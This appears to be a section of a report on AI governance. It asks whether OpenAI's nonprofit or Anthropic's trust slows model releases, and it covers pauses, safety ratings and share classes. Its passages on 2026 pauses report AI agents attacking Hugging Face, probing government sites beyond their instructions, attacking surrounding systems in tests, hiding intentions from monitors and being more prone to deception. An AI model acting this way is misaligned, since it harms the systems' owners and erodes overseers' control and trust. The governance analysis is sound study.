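Under Apollo's terms, OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information from its two public reports, but may not ask it to remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so. These terms offer reasonable protection against censorship, though a determined company could still make the reports vague.

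Employees also have to feel safe talking to outsiders. In October the three safety researchers whom OpenAI had dismissed wrote to the committee. Two of them had worked on the Hugging Face investigation, including Tomek Korbak, who had been METR's technical contact. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni argue that their dismissals made former colleagues afraid to raise concerns or work with outside experts. The three asked OpenAI to keep Altman's promise. They have an obvious interest in defending their conduct. But even if OpenAI was right to dismiss them, the committee should worry about staff being afraid to speak up, because staff are likely to see a danger before any director does.

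None of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. The committee could commission one that does and have the assessors report to Kolter instead of management. It would not need the company's permission, because the restructuring agreements let the nonprofit's board decide what support it reasonably needs.

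## Whether nonprofit-controlled developers release models more slowly

The release decisions that AI companies have announced or reporters have uncovered give little sign that nonprofit control makes a developer slower. OpenAI has rushed some models and held back others under the same nonprofit, while Google, which is not under nonprofit control, kept a chatbot from the public for almost two years. OpenAI's safety committee has made two formal requests for delay, but outsiders cannot judge the company's speed from them.

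### Release and pause decisions since 2021

In the table, "management" means that executives announced the decision or reportedly made it, and that any role the directors or trustees played is not public.

| Date | Company | Form of control | What it held back or hurried | For how long | Who decided | Stated reason |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| May 2021 to March 2023 | Google | Founders' votes | Held back LaMDA | 22 months | Management | Safety and fairness standards |
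| Spring 2022 to March 2023 | Anthropic | Founders, before the trust | Held back the first Claude | About a year | Management | Not speeding up AI progress |
| August 2022 to March 2023 | OpenAI | Nonprofit | Held back GPT-4 | Seven months | Management | Making it safer |
| November 2022 | OpenAI | Nonprofit | Hurried ChatGPT | Ready in 13 days | Management; the board reportedly did not know | Learning from users |
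| May 2024 | OpenAI | Nonprofit | Hurried GPT-4o | One week of tests for catastrophic risks | Management | OpenAI denies cutting corners |
| July to August 2025 | OpenAI | Nonprofit | Held back its open-weight model | 25 days | Management | More safety tests |
| April to June 2026 | Anthropic | Trust | Restricted Claude Mythos Preview | About two months | Management | Risk of cyberattacks |
| Summer 2026 | OpenAI | Nonprofit | Paused training of its latest models | Two weeks; longer for the largest run | Management | Securing its research systems |
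| Summer 2026 | Anthropic | Trust | Paused training of unreleased models | Several weeks | Management | Adding monitoring and containment |
| 7 August to 3 September 2026 | OpenAI | Nonprofit | Slowed GPT-6 Astra | Up to 27 days | Management | Possible "critical" hacking ability |
| From 25 September 2026 | OpenAI | Nonprofit | Paused training of its latest models | No end date given | Management | Agents exceeding their instructions |
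| 28 September 2026 | OpenAI | Nonprofit | Withheld GPT-6.1 Astra | Cancelled an October release | Management | Failure to stay within its authority |

### The chatbot race

Google announced LaMDA, a language model for open-ended conversation, in May 2021. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2023 that two researchers, Daniel De Freitas and Noam Shazeer, had pressed Google to let the public use their chatbot. Executives refused because the chatbot did not meet the company's standards for safety and fairness. Both left in 2021 and founded Character.AI, a chatbot company. Google released Bard, which ran on LaMDA, in March 2023, less than four months after ChatGPT appeared.

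Google also had commercial reasons to wait. Its search business depended on people trusting its answers. CNBC reported that Jeff Dean, who led Google's AI research, told staff in December 2022 that the company had more reputation to lose than a start-up. So a profitable company can release models slowly without a nonprofit controlling it. But Google's caution did not last long once a rival had a popular product.

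Anthropic gave up more by delaying its first model. In a March 2023 essay on AI safety, it said that it had trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it. The company did not want to speed up AI progress, and it released Claude only after the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed. Anthropic's trust did not exist yet, so the founders deserve the credit for the delay.

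OpenAI has released some models much faster than others. It finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it the following March, and says it spent more than six months in between making the model safer. During those months it also rushed to launch ChatGPT. The New York Times reported that executives told staff in mid-November to get a chatbot ready, partly because they feared a rival would release one first, and that it went online 13 days later. In May 2024 OpenAI released GPT-4o after compressing its tests for catastrophic risks into one week, according to The Washington Post. OpenAI said it had not cut corners but admitted that the launch had been stressful for staff.

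The figures exaggerate the difference, because GPT-4's seven months cover all the work between training and release, whereas GPT-4o's week covers only one set of tests. Still, the nonprofit had the same legal powers throughout, so those powers cannot explain why OpenAI took its time over one model and rushed two others. A supporter of nonprofit control could attribute GPT-4o's rushed release to a board that became less demanding after Altman's return in November 2023, but not ChatGPT's, because OpenAI launched it under the old board.

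### Restricted and postponed releases

In July 2025 Sam Altman postponed OpenAI's open-weight model, meaning one that anyone can download and run. He said OpenAI needed to run more safety tests and could not take the model back once it was public. OpenAI released it on 5 August, 25 days after he announced the delay. The delay was sensible but short, and any developer would have the same reason to wait.

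Companies also postpone models that aren't good enough. The Wall Street Journal reported that Meta delayed Behemoth, its largest model at the time, in 2025 because engineers were struggling to improve it sufficiently. If Meta had said the delay was for safety, outsiders would have found it hard to prove otherwise.

A company can also release a model only to a few customers. Anthropic did this in April 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview, which was unusually good at finding and exploiting security flaws. Only approved organisations could use it (Kobie, 2026, *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries*). Anthropic released a safer version of Mythos in June, and its head of product management for research called that release "deliberately more conservative" (Axios, 2026, *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*).

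OpenAI took much the same approach with GPT-6 Astra in September. It gave selected organisations access first and paying users access days later, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), while a small group of testers got its most advanced hacking abilities. Anthropic's restricted stage lasted about two months, so on this comparison Anthropic, which has a trust, was slower than OpenAI, which has a nonprofit. However, OpenAI had spent several weeks strengthening Astra's safeguards before anyone outside the company could use it.

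### The August 2026 pause

After its agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning (training a model by trial and error to earn rewards) for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), it used the time to make its research systems more secure and extend its monitoring. It announced this on 18 August and kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August.

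OpenAI estimates that the new monitoring adds about 20% to the computing needed for the work it covers. A company with a fixed number of chips for that work can therefore do only 83% as much of it as before (100/120). This slows development continuously, but it does not appear as a delay.

OpenAI was also slowing Astra over a separate concern, its hacking ability. On 7 August, the company said it could not rule out that the model had reached "critical", the top level for this ability in its Preparedness Framework. A model reaches that level if, for example, it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and build working attacks on them without human help. All earlier OpenAI models were at least one level below (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is slowing down its next model over 'critical' cyber risk*). Further tests confirmed that Astra had reached the critical level. In one test, it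 took control of a well-protected browser and ran commands on the computer behind it.

Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggests that the Astra delay was the first time a frontier developer publicly slowed a model because of its hacking ability. The length of the delay is uncertain because OpenAI had not announced an earlier release date. It released Astra 27 days after the warning, but it might have waited some of that time anyway.

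Whether Astra was safe enough by then is disputed. OpenAI tested whether models would attack the systems around them when given very hard security tasks. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, tried to in 56% of tests without its usual safeguards, and Astra never did. But OpenAI acknowledges in its *Safety overview* (2026) that Astra was better at hiding its intentions from monitors when researchers told it to try. Later that month, the UK's AI Security Institute found that Astra carried out unauthorised attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. OpenAI slowed down, but the extra weeks did not stop Astra from carrying out such attacks in simulations.

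### The September pause and GPT-6.1 Astra

On 25 September OpenAI disclosed that its agents had gone beyond their instructions on federal government websites over the summer. Within hours it paused training of its latest models again. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* quotes OpenAI's promise to resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards", and reports that the company expected to have to pause again as AI develops. Outsiders cannot check whether OpenAI has met its condition for resuming, though the condition sounds stricter than a fixed two-week pause.

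Three days later, OpenAI said it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authority and for telling users what it had done, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026) adds that the model was more prone to deception than earlier models.

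Withholding GPT-6.1 Astra is OpenAI's most impressive decision in the table, because the model was a better product in one way: it was less likely to give up when a task became difficult. OpenAI withheld it the day before its annual developer conference, when a new model would have been especially useful, and some users promised to switch to Anthropic. The sacrifice was limited, however, because OpenAI kept most of the work by planning to build later models on the same base.

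The pauses also had little visible effect on OpenAI's other releases. It released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, and GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna on 22 September. When it withheld GPT-6.1 Astra, it said other new models would follow soon, according to Israel National News' *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards*. In August, Altman had said the slowdown would affect later models, not the next ones, according to SmarterX. So the full effect might take months to appear.

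### Who was behind OpenAI's decisions?

Executives announced all of OpenAI's 2026 decisions. None of the company's statements on the August pause or Astra's release mentions the nonprofit's board or its safety committee. The committee's only public role that summer was reviewing the Hugging Face attack. The Next Web's *15 states want every record of the OpenAI agent* mentions that review and OpenAI's use of outside advisers.

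The committee may have acted despite that silence, since its earlier requests for delay also stayed private until its chair testified. But nobody outside OpenAI can credit the nonprofit with these decisions, and an executive trying to show that nonprofit control works would have had an obvious reason to mention the committee.

OpenAI's own rules best explain the Astra slowdown. AFP's *OpenAI slows advanced AI development after cyberattack* (2026) reports that the rules required stronger safeguards before the company could continue developing a model that might be at the critical level. Astra had taken no part in the Hugging Face attack, and the warning came from internal tests that the public had not seen. Executives could have interpreted the results more generously, but they published their doubts, and a White House official said that OpenAI had informed the administration voluntarily.

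A company can adopt rules like these without a nonprofit, but it can also remove them. Anthropic promised to pause training if its models became too powerful for it to control, but dropped the promise in February 2026. It argued that the world could become less safe if a careful developer paused while others continued. OpenAI followed its rule before announcing that it would rewrite the framework.

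Outside pressure is a more plausible cause of the training pauses. Members of Congress proposed an AI Kill Switch Act in July, according to Rep. Lieu's office. On 3 August, 15 states sent OpenAI a letter demanding that it account for the attack, according to the Iowa Attorney General's *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI* (2026). OpenAI says it stopped some research work immediately after the attack, probably before that letter. Alabama's subpoena came on 24 August, too late to have caused the first pause. The timing of the September pause fits pressure better, since it came within hours of an embarrassing disclosure by OpenAI and four days before a meeting between AI executives and President Trump.

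OpenAI's staff wanted caution too. Associated Press' *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (2026) attributes the delay of GPT-6.1 Astra to concerns that the company's researchers had raised. Several senior safety staff had already left OpenAI by August, and Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, argued that more researchers would have left if OpenAI had not paused, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). The threat of resignations, which had defeated the board in November 2023, gave management a reason to be careful in 2026, and it would have done so at a company with no nonprofit.

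### Comparing OpenAI with its rivals

Anthropic's and OpenAI's announcements in August were a misleading basis for ranking the two companies. On 14 August Anthropic said it would not need to pause work on its most capable models if it followed its safeguards. OpenAI announced its pause four days later, and commentators remarked that the two companies seemed to have swapped roles. But at the start of September Anthropic disclosed that it too had paused training of unreleased models, for several weeks, after its models had taken unauthorised actions. It told Axios that it had used the time to install live monitoring and strengthen the barriers around its test environments (*Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*, 2026).

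*Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) described Anthropic as the second of the leading developers to reveal a pause. Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had therefore not announced one by early September, although Meta had reported a similar incident. This is the best evidence in the table for the view that control by people without a financial stake makes a developer slower. If two of the five developers had paused at random, the chance that they were the two with a nonprofit or a trust would have been one in ten.

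One in ten is weak evidence, and the pauses were not random. OpenAI and Anthropic had more reason to pause because they had the most advanced models and some of the most serious incidents. A company with less capable models may never reach the level at which its rules require it to stop.

Counting announced delays can also rank companies in the wrong order. Suppose one company plans to release each model two months after training and postpones two models in ten by a month, so its average wait is 2.2 months. A second company plans for four months and never postpones. For every ten models each company releases, a list of delays would include two from the faster company and none from the slower one. A fair comparison would need the date each company finished training each model and the date it originally planned to release it, but companies rarely publish either.

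### What independent ratings show

Safety ratings cover work that release dates don't reflect. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the published safety rules of 12 developers against 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. A company that adopted the best practice among the 12 on each criterion would have scored 54%.

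Anthropic scored 75% for having an executive responsible for risk, and only G42, Cohere and Microsoft mentioned anything similar. OpenAI, Google and Meta got no credit. This suggests that nonprofit control had not led OpenAI to build the internal oversight that other dangerous industries expect. The score does not assess OpenAI's safety committee, however, since a committee of directors is a different kind of check from an executive.

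Stelling and colleagues also found that most companies used phrases such as "may consider" when discussing a pause in development, and often left unclear who would make the final decision. The study scored companies' documents, not their conduct, and within about two months the highest-scoring company had dropped its promise to pause.

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, publishes a broader AI Safety Index. The institute collects evidence on about three dozen indicators in six areas, such as risk assessment, current harms and governance, and asks independent experts to grade each company. The table shows each company's grade from the December 2025 edition, who controls the company, and what those people think about AI risk.

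| Developer | Control | Founders' or owners' views on AI risk | Grade |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | Trust | Founded the company because of it | C+ |
| OpenAI | Nonprofit | Founded the laboratory partly because of it | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | Google's founders | DeepMind's founders have long warned about it | C |
| xAI | Elon Musk | Has long warned about it | D |
| Meta | Mark Zuckerberg | Has dismissed doomsday warnings | D |

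The two developers with a nonprofit or a trust have the best grades, but Google DeepMind is only one step behind them. It is three steps ahead of Meta and xAI, even though founders hold the voting power at all three, so something other than the form of control must explain that larger gap. Founders' views explain it better, except that Musk has warned about AI for more than a decade and his company still got a D. Founders' statements about risk are evidently a poor guide to their companies' grades unless the founders also spend money on reducing it.

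The index also slightly favours nonprofit control because it has included a company's legal structure among its indicators. All of these grades are low, and no company got better than a D for its plans to keep very capable AI under control.

### Other reasons to go fast or slow

A company's position in the race may matter more than its board. Anthropic felt able to release Claude in 2023 partly because others had caught up. Helen Toner, who called OpenAI's September decision a good one, said in WBOI's *OpenAI stops training latests models, citing safety concerns* (2026) that all the leading developers are locked in a race, and asked whether the public can trust them when "there's a competitor breathing down their neck". A leader can withstand a short delay that might drive away many of a third-place company's customers. But a leader with a close rival has the most to lose from a long delay.

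A release slowed by a shortage of computing power can look like caution. In February 2025 Altman said that OpenAI had run out of chips, so it released GPT-4.5 first to subscribers on its most expensive plan. A company in the same position could restrict a model for a few weeks and call this a safety measure. Both reasons can be true, since a model that needs constant monitoring also needs more chips.

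Governments also affect when models are available. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, and customers did not get them back until 1 July, according to Lawfare. The interruption was longer than OpenAI's two-week training pause, but neither Anthropic's trust nor its founders chose it, so those 19 days are not evidence of a careful board. OpenAI and Anthropic also take part in a voluntary federal review of new models. The government has not published the details, so the review could delay a release without the public knowing.

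Lawsuits and investigations give executives a personal reason to be careful, whoever appoints the board. After July, OpenAI's lawyers would have known that any further accident could be used as evidence against the company. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI denied that the August safeguards were a direct reaction to the Hugging Face attack alone. That may be true, but a company facing legal action would have good reason to say so even if it weren't.

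Both companies were also preparing to sell shares to the public while they paused. A serious accident just before a share offering could ruin it, so even directors who cared only about money might accept a delay. But investors also want growth, and Jackson saw signs in September that they were reacting badly to talk of unsafe models. The planned offerings could have made OpenAI more or less careful, and nothing it has published shows which.

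## Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust as a different design

Anthropic has no nonprofit owner. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust elects directors through a share that the trustees cannot sell and that gives them no part of the profits. The OpenAI Foundation, by contrast, has both votes and a valuable stake in OpenAI.

Anthropic keeps its charitable money separate from the trust. It has pledged at least 5% of its stock to a "public benefit" fund, according to La Nación's *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*. That would be about $100 billion at its recent $2 trillion valuation, and the fund's shares will carry no voting rights. Anthropic's trustees therefore have no endowment that grows when a new model sells well, so in Glaeser and Shleifer's model they should place almost no value on a dollar of surplus. But directors make the company's decisions, and Anthropic's description of the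 trust does not rule out directors having a financial stake.

The directors the trust elects owe the same balanced duties as directors of any other public benefit corporation. The trustees must also aim for that balance, because the trust has the same legal purpose as the company. Unlike OpenAI's directors, nobody at Anthropic has a duty to put the mission alone first on safety.

### Why the founders wanted a trust

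Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, published in 2023, starts from externalities, the harms and benefits that a deal brings to people who did not agree to it. Customers, workers and suppliers can bargain with a company, but the general public cannot. Only stockholders can elect, remove and sue directors, so directors have good reason to put stockholders first. Anthropic's founders thought this incentive would work badly for AI because the technology's effects on outsiders could be enormous.

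With public benefit status alone, directors would not lose their jobs for ignoring the public. The founders wanted the trust to be "a different kind of stockholder", able to replace directors who neglected the mission. They did not expect it to intervene in ordinary business. Among other things, they wanted it to ensure that executives had reason to check future models for catastrophic risks, even if a rival released first. They called the trust an experiment and said they were not yet ready to recommend it to others.

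All seven of Anthropic's founders had worked at OpenAI, and Dario Amodei wrote most of the OpenAI Charter, according to Time's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes*. An early version of the trust appears in Anthropic's 2021 investment documents, so it was not a reaction to Sam Altman's 2023 dismissal.

When OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, Anthropic's investors and clients asked whether the same thing could happen at Anthropic. Brian Israel, then Anthropic's general counsel, told them it couldn't. A comment on *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Long-Term Benefit Trust* argues that he was probably wrong about the law, because directors of a public benefit corporation could dismiss the chief executive and win in court even if shareholders lost heavily, provided the directors had properly considered shareholders' interests. The commenter still took Israel's assurance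 as a sign that the trust would not restrain Anthropic in practice. That is weak evidence, because a lawyer calming investors during a rival's crisis would play down the risk whatever the trustees were like.

### How the trust got its seats

The trust began with the right to elect one of five directors, rising to two and then three. Anthropic said it went slowly because a young company often works best with few people to consult, and because a gradual start would let it correct mistakes in an untested design. At the same time, it created a board seat for its newer investors.

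*Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* quotes the charter in force at the time, which gave the trust its final seat on 24 May 2027 or eight months after the board determined that Anthropic had raised $6 billion, whichever came first. In late May 2024, Time reported that Anthropic had raised $7 billion over the previous year. If the board counted all of that money immediately, the trust could have elected a majority of the board from about January 2025. Anthropic did not announce a majority until April 2026.

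| Director | Background | Joined the board | Chosen by the trust? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Jay Kreps | Chief executive of the data company Confluent | 2024; left 22 May 2026 | Yes |
| Reed Hastings | Co-founder of Netflix | 2025 | Yes |
| Chris Liddell | Former Trump White House official | 13 February 2026 | Unclear |
| Vas Narasimhan | Chief executive of the drug company Novartis | 14 April 2026 | Yes |

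When Narasimhan joined in 2026, Anthropic said that directors appointed by the trust now made up most of the board, which is hard to reconcile with these names. Ewan Kingston, a business ethics professor, reasoned in a forum comment that a majority of seven is four, so Anthropic must have counted either Liddell or Daniela Amodei, its president and co-founder, as the trust's choice. He thinks Amodei is more likely. If so, one of the founders was part of the majority that was supposed to hold them to their mission.

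Kreps left 38 days after the announcement. That reduced the trust's directors to three out of six, and Kingston found no timetable for replacing him.

### Who the trustees are

Anthropic's board chose the first five trustees after a year-long search. Since then the trustees have elected their own successors to one-year terms.

| Trustee | Background | Joined | In Kingston's 2026 list? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
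| Neil Buddy Shah (chair) | Global health | 2023 | Yes |
| Kanika Bahl | Head of the charity Evidence Action | 2023 | No |
| Zach Robinson | Head of the charity Effective Ventures US | 2023 | No |
| Jason Matheny | Head of the research organisation RAND | 2023 | No |
| Paul Christiano | AI alignment researcher | 2023 | No |
| Richard Fontaine | National security | 2025 | Yes |
| Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar | Former California Supreme Court justice | January 2026 | No |
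| Ben Bernanke | Former chair of the US Federal Reserve | July 2026 | Yes |

Kingston may have overlooked Cuéllar, who had joined only that January. Either way, the trust had fewer than its intended five members.

Critics worry more about expertise than about numbers. Christiano and Matheny, the trustees who knew most about AI safety, have left, and Christiano now sits on the safety committee of OpenAI's nonprofit. thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* concludes that the trust looks like a good governance body but "not an AI safety body". Anthropic said of Fontaine's appointment that AI increasingly affects national security, which is a fair reason to want him. Bernanke managed a financial crisis and, by Kingston's account, has endorsed *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book that argues superhuman AI would kill humanity. Neither man's career would prepare him to find a flaw in a technical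 argument that a model is safe, but the trust could hire people who can.

### Five classes of shares

Anthropic's shares began trading on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. The company and some existing shareholders sold about 980 million shares at $83 each, raising $81.3 billion, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. Anthropic has five classes of stock, according to the filing for the sale.

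| Class | Main holders | Votes | Part of the profits? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | Public investors, founders and staff | One per share, together 49.9% of general votes | Yes |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | On a few special matters | No |
| F | Founder LLC, a company run by the seven co-founders | 50.1% of general votes | No |
| N | Business partners such as Google and Amazon, and the public benefit fund | Almost none | Yes |
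| T | The trust | Elects the trust's directors | No |

Anthropic's Class N is the opposite of OpenAI's shares of the same name, which carry the OpenAI Foundation's power over the board.

According to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, each co-founder still at the company has one vote in Founder LLC, and the majority decides how the LLC casts its entire 50.1% of the voting rights. Dario Amodei therefore needs the support of three of the other six founders to control a shareholder vote. If three founders left, three of the remaining four could control it. UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights through Founder LLC* explains that the founders' voting power does not shrink if they sell shares or if Anthropic issues more.

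The Los Angeles Times column *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026) complained that public shareholders will have "zero voice". They do have votes, but even if they all agree, they can't outvote Founder LLC in an ordinary election.

The founders have much more at stake in the company's fortunes than the trustees do. Each holds more than 240 million Class A shares, including some options, worth about $20 billion at the offering price. They have promised to give away 80% of their wealth, which would still leave each of them about $4 billion.

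### What happens if the trust and the founders disagree

La Nación reports that the trust elects three of the seven directors by itself and the other shareholders elect three. The trust nominates the seventh, but cannot appoint or remove that person without the consent of the board's nominating committee, which the founders are likely to control. Most summaries of the filing include this seat in the trust's total, giving it four.

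Nasdaq normally requires a nominating committee of independent directors, but it exempts "controlled companies". Anthropic qualifies because the trust can elect most of its board. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that Anthropic has used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei, one of its founders, on the committee. The exemption therefore lets a founder help decide who fills the seat that gives the trust's appointees a majority.

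Suppose the trustees replace their three directors with people who will vote to dismiss Dario Amodei. If the three directors elected by shareholders vote to keep him, the seventh director decides, and the trustees cannot replace that director without the committee's consent. If the seventh seat is empty, the vote is three to three and Amodei stays.

The trust is better placed to defend existing safety rules than to stop a release that those rules allow. Executives can normally release a model without a board vote, so a tied board would not stop them. But if they needed the board to approve a weaker safety policy, the trust's three directors could block it with a tied vote.

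Law professor Stavros Gadinis told La Nación that the trust has limited power to hold Anthropic to its mission, because it does not control everyday decisions and may be unable to remove a majority of directors. He thinks questions from a public company's investors could be as powerful a check. Investors will get more information than before, though they are more likely to ask about revenue than about safety tests.

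Once most of the founders have left, the Class F share disappears and ordinary shareholders gain control of general votes. The board then divides into three groups with staggered three-year terms, so an outsider who buys up shares cannot replace all the directors at once. thezvi concludes that the trust would run Anthropic from then on. But he expects this to happen well after the point when Anthropic thinks AI will have transformed the world, in which case the founders will make the most dangerous decisions.

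The filing also addresses the possible loss of the trust's share. If the share passed to someone with no commitment to the mission, directors would still have to follow the rules on Anthropic's public-benefit purpose. Directors can satisfy those rules more easily than they could satisfy a determined trustee, because they decide how to balance that purpose against other interests.

### Who can overrule the trustees

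Until 2026 the main threat to the trust was Anthropic's investors, because a large enough majority of stockholders could change the trust's powers without the trustees' agreement. The trust's lawyers called this "a kind of failsafe" when they explained their design on the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance. The required majority was to grow as the trust gained board seats. In 2024 *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* objected that Anthropic had not published the thresholds, so outsiders could not tell whether a few big investors could meet them.

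The Harvard law professor Jesse Fried thinks the investors' power was the best part of the design. Gioino (2026), in *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*, describes Fried's paper with Idan Reiter, which compares Anthropic and OpenAI with the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's. When Unilever bought Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it accepted a group of independent directors who could overrule it to protect the brand's social mission. In 2021 those directors refused to renew the licence of the company's Israeli licensee. Boycotts and lawsuits followed, seven American states sold pension investments in Unilever, and its market value fell by more than $20 billion, though some of the drop probably had other causes. Unilever then gave the licensee permanent rights to sell the ice cream, which the directors had tried to prevent.

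Fried expects trustees to push for moderate changes and back down before a fight if they know that investors can remove them. This restraint would avoid another conflict like the one at Ben & Jerry's, and it might work well for disputes over how much to spend on safety research. But it is a poor way to stop a catastrophe. If the trustees believed that a model might kill a great many people, the public would want them to hold firm even if every investor objected.

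The share filing appears to have changed who can overrule the trust. As thezvi reads it, the founders can now do so with the support of employees, who vote through their Class E shares. OpenAI's staff had to threaten to leave in 2023, but Anthropic's staff could vote with the founders to overrule the trust.

Class E votes depend almost entirely on how many shares an employee has pledged to charity, so the employees with the most votes should be less motivated by personal gain than OpenAI's staff were. But they may still want the share price to rise to benefit the causes they care about.

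### What the trust has changed

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out how the company assesses catastrophic risks and decides whether to go ahead with a model. Under earlier versions, the company consulted the trustees about changes to the policy and sent them its safety reports before a release. The board approved the changes. The trustees could object, but their consent was not required.

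In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy and dropped its promise to pause if a model became too powerful to control. The trustees' opinion of this is not public. By Anthropic's count, the directors they had appointed were not yet a majority of the board. If the trust was already entitled to appoint a majority, its slowness in filling seats may have left it without control over the most important change in the policy's history, although there is no evidence that its directors would have voted differently.

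The rewritten policy also gave the trustees approval power over some of Anthropic's Risk Reports, which the company now publishes to explain why it thinks the benefits of its models justify their dangers. When that reasoning depends partly on marginal risk, meaning the danger a model adds given that competitors' models already exist, both the board and the trust must approve the report, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. A second opinion is sensible here because a company in a race can easily believe that someone else's model can already do the same thing, and every developer can use that argument at once.

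The approval right is the closest thing Anthropic has to a safety veto, but management can influence when it applies. If executives argue that a model is safe enough regardless of what competitors do, they would not need the trustees' approval. The right also depends on a voluntary policy, which Anthropic amended four more times between February and July.

One of those amendments strengthened the trust. On 29 April, Anthropic (2026) let the trustees request an outside review of a Risk Report and approve the reviewers, and promised them regular briefings. Previously, the policy required an outside review only if the model was extremely capable and Anthropic judged that it had heavily redacted the report. The amendment came 15 days after Anthropic announced the trust's majority. The trustees may have asked for it, but nobody has said so.

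| Question | The trust's role |
| --- | --- |
| Who fills three of the board seats | Decides |
| Who fills the seventh seat | Nominates, subject to the committee's consent |
| Whether to dismiss the chief executive | None, except through directors |
| Whether to rely on marginal risk in a Risk Report | Must approve, along with the board |
| Whether outsiders review a Risk Report | Can request a review and approves the reviewers |
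| Certain major changes to the business | Receives notice |
| Whether to release a particular model | No known power of its own |

No public record shows the trustees refusing to approve a report, or delaying or changing a release. They may have been involved in Anthropic's decisions to restrict Claude Mythos Preview and to pause training in the summer of 2026, but the company's announcements do not show it. The chair of OpenAI's safety committee had to testify in court, but no Anthropic trustee has, so the trust may have done more than outsiders can see.

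Fried thinks the trust must slow Anthropic down somewhat, since executives and investors have to persuade an extra group. That is plausible for changes to the company's structure, but there is no example of it happening with model releases.

### Have the founders shaped both sides?

A forum post, *What could be more topical on the EAF*, calls Anthropic's trust and board weak, opaque and open to investors' influence. The founders' influence is easier to demonstrate, because their board picked the original trustees, who must consult the directors and the chief executive before choosing new ones. The trustees must also ask the company for information, which it can withhold to protect customers' secrets or avoid unreasonable expense.

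Anthropic's lawyers defend these ties as a way to combine independence with a close working relationship. This defense has some merit, because trustees who never spoke to the company would make bad appointments. The information right is also broad, and it would have been useful to OpenAI's directors in 2023. But trustees who depend on executives for information may learn of a problem late, and those with one-year terms can lose their seats soon after a disagreement.

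The founders' main reply is that they can be trusted to put safety first. On the day trading began, Dario Amodei promised that Anthropic would take "as long as is necessary" to be confident its systems were safe, and would not bend to business or political pressure. The day before, about 80 researchers, executives and academics had called the company reckless, partly because its AI is getting better at building new versions of itself, according to The National's *Anthropic IPO is largest in history, overtaking SpaceX* (2026). Anthropic's own policy is less firm than Amodei's promise. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the company says it cannot commit to following its recommendations for the whole industry if competitors do not.

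If Amodei keeps his promise, the trustees will have little to do. They matter if he breaks it or mistakenly believes a model is safe. In either case, they would have to notice the problem, disagree with him, and win over the seventh director. None of this has happened in public.

### Compared with OpenAI's nonprofit

| | OpenAI Foundation | Long-Term Benefit Trust |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Financial stake in the company | Perhaps 22%, plus a warrant | None |
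| Directors it appoints | All of them | Three of seven alone, and a fourth with consent |
| Directors' duty on safety | The mission only | A balance |
| People on both bodies | Nine of the Foundation's 11 directors | None known |
| Who can enforce its purpose | The attorneys general of California and Delaware | The company and groups of large, long-term stockholders |
| Safety veto | Its safety committee can halt any release | Approval of some Risk Reports |

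OpenAI's nonprofit has stronger legal powers, backed by agreements with public officials. Anthropic's trustees are better placed to judge independently, because they do not sit on the board they are supposed to check and the Trust does not gain financially when the company does. A new developer could combine the two designs by giving trustees like Anthropic's the veto that OpenAI's nonprofit holds.

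Enforcement is the weakest part of Anthropic's design. The company and its stockholders can go to court if the trustees neglect their purpose, but they are the parties the trust exists to restrain, so they would have no reason to sue trustees for being too lenient with the company.

The difference matters when a company wants to change how it is governed. Fried would not be surprised if OpenAI asked the attorneys general to loosen the 2025 agreements because its structure made a share offering difficult, but the attorneys general could refuse. Anthropic gave its founders 50.1% of the general votes shortly before its own offering, and it had no comparable agreement with an attorney general that could have prevented this.

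## What hospitals, nursing homes and foundation-owned companies show

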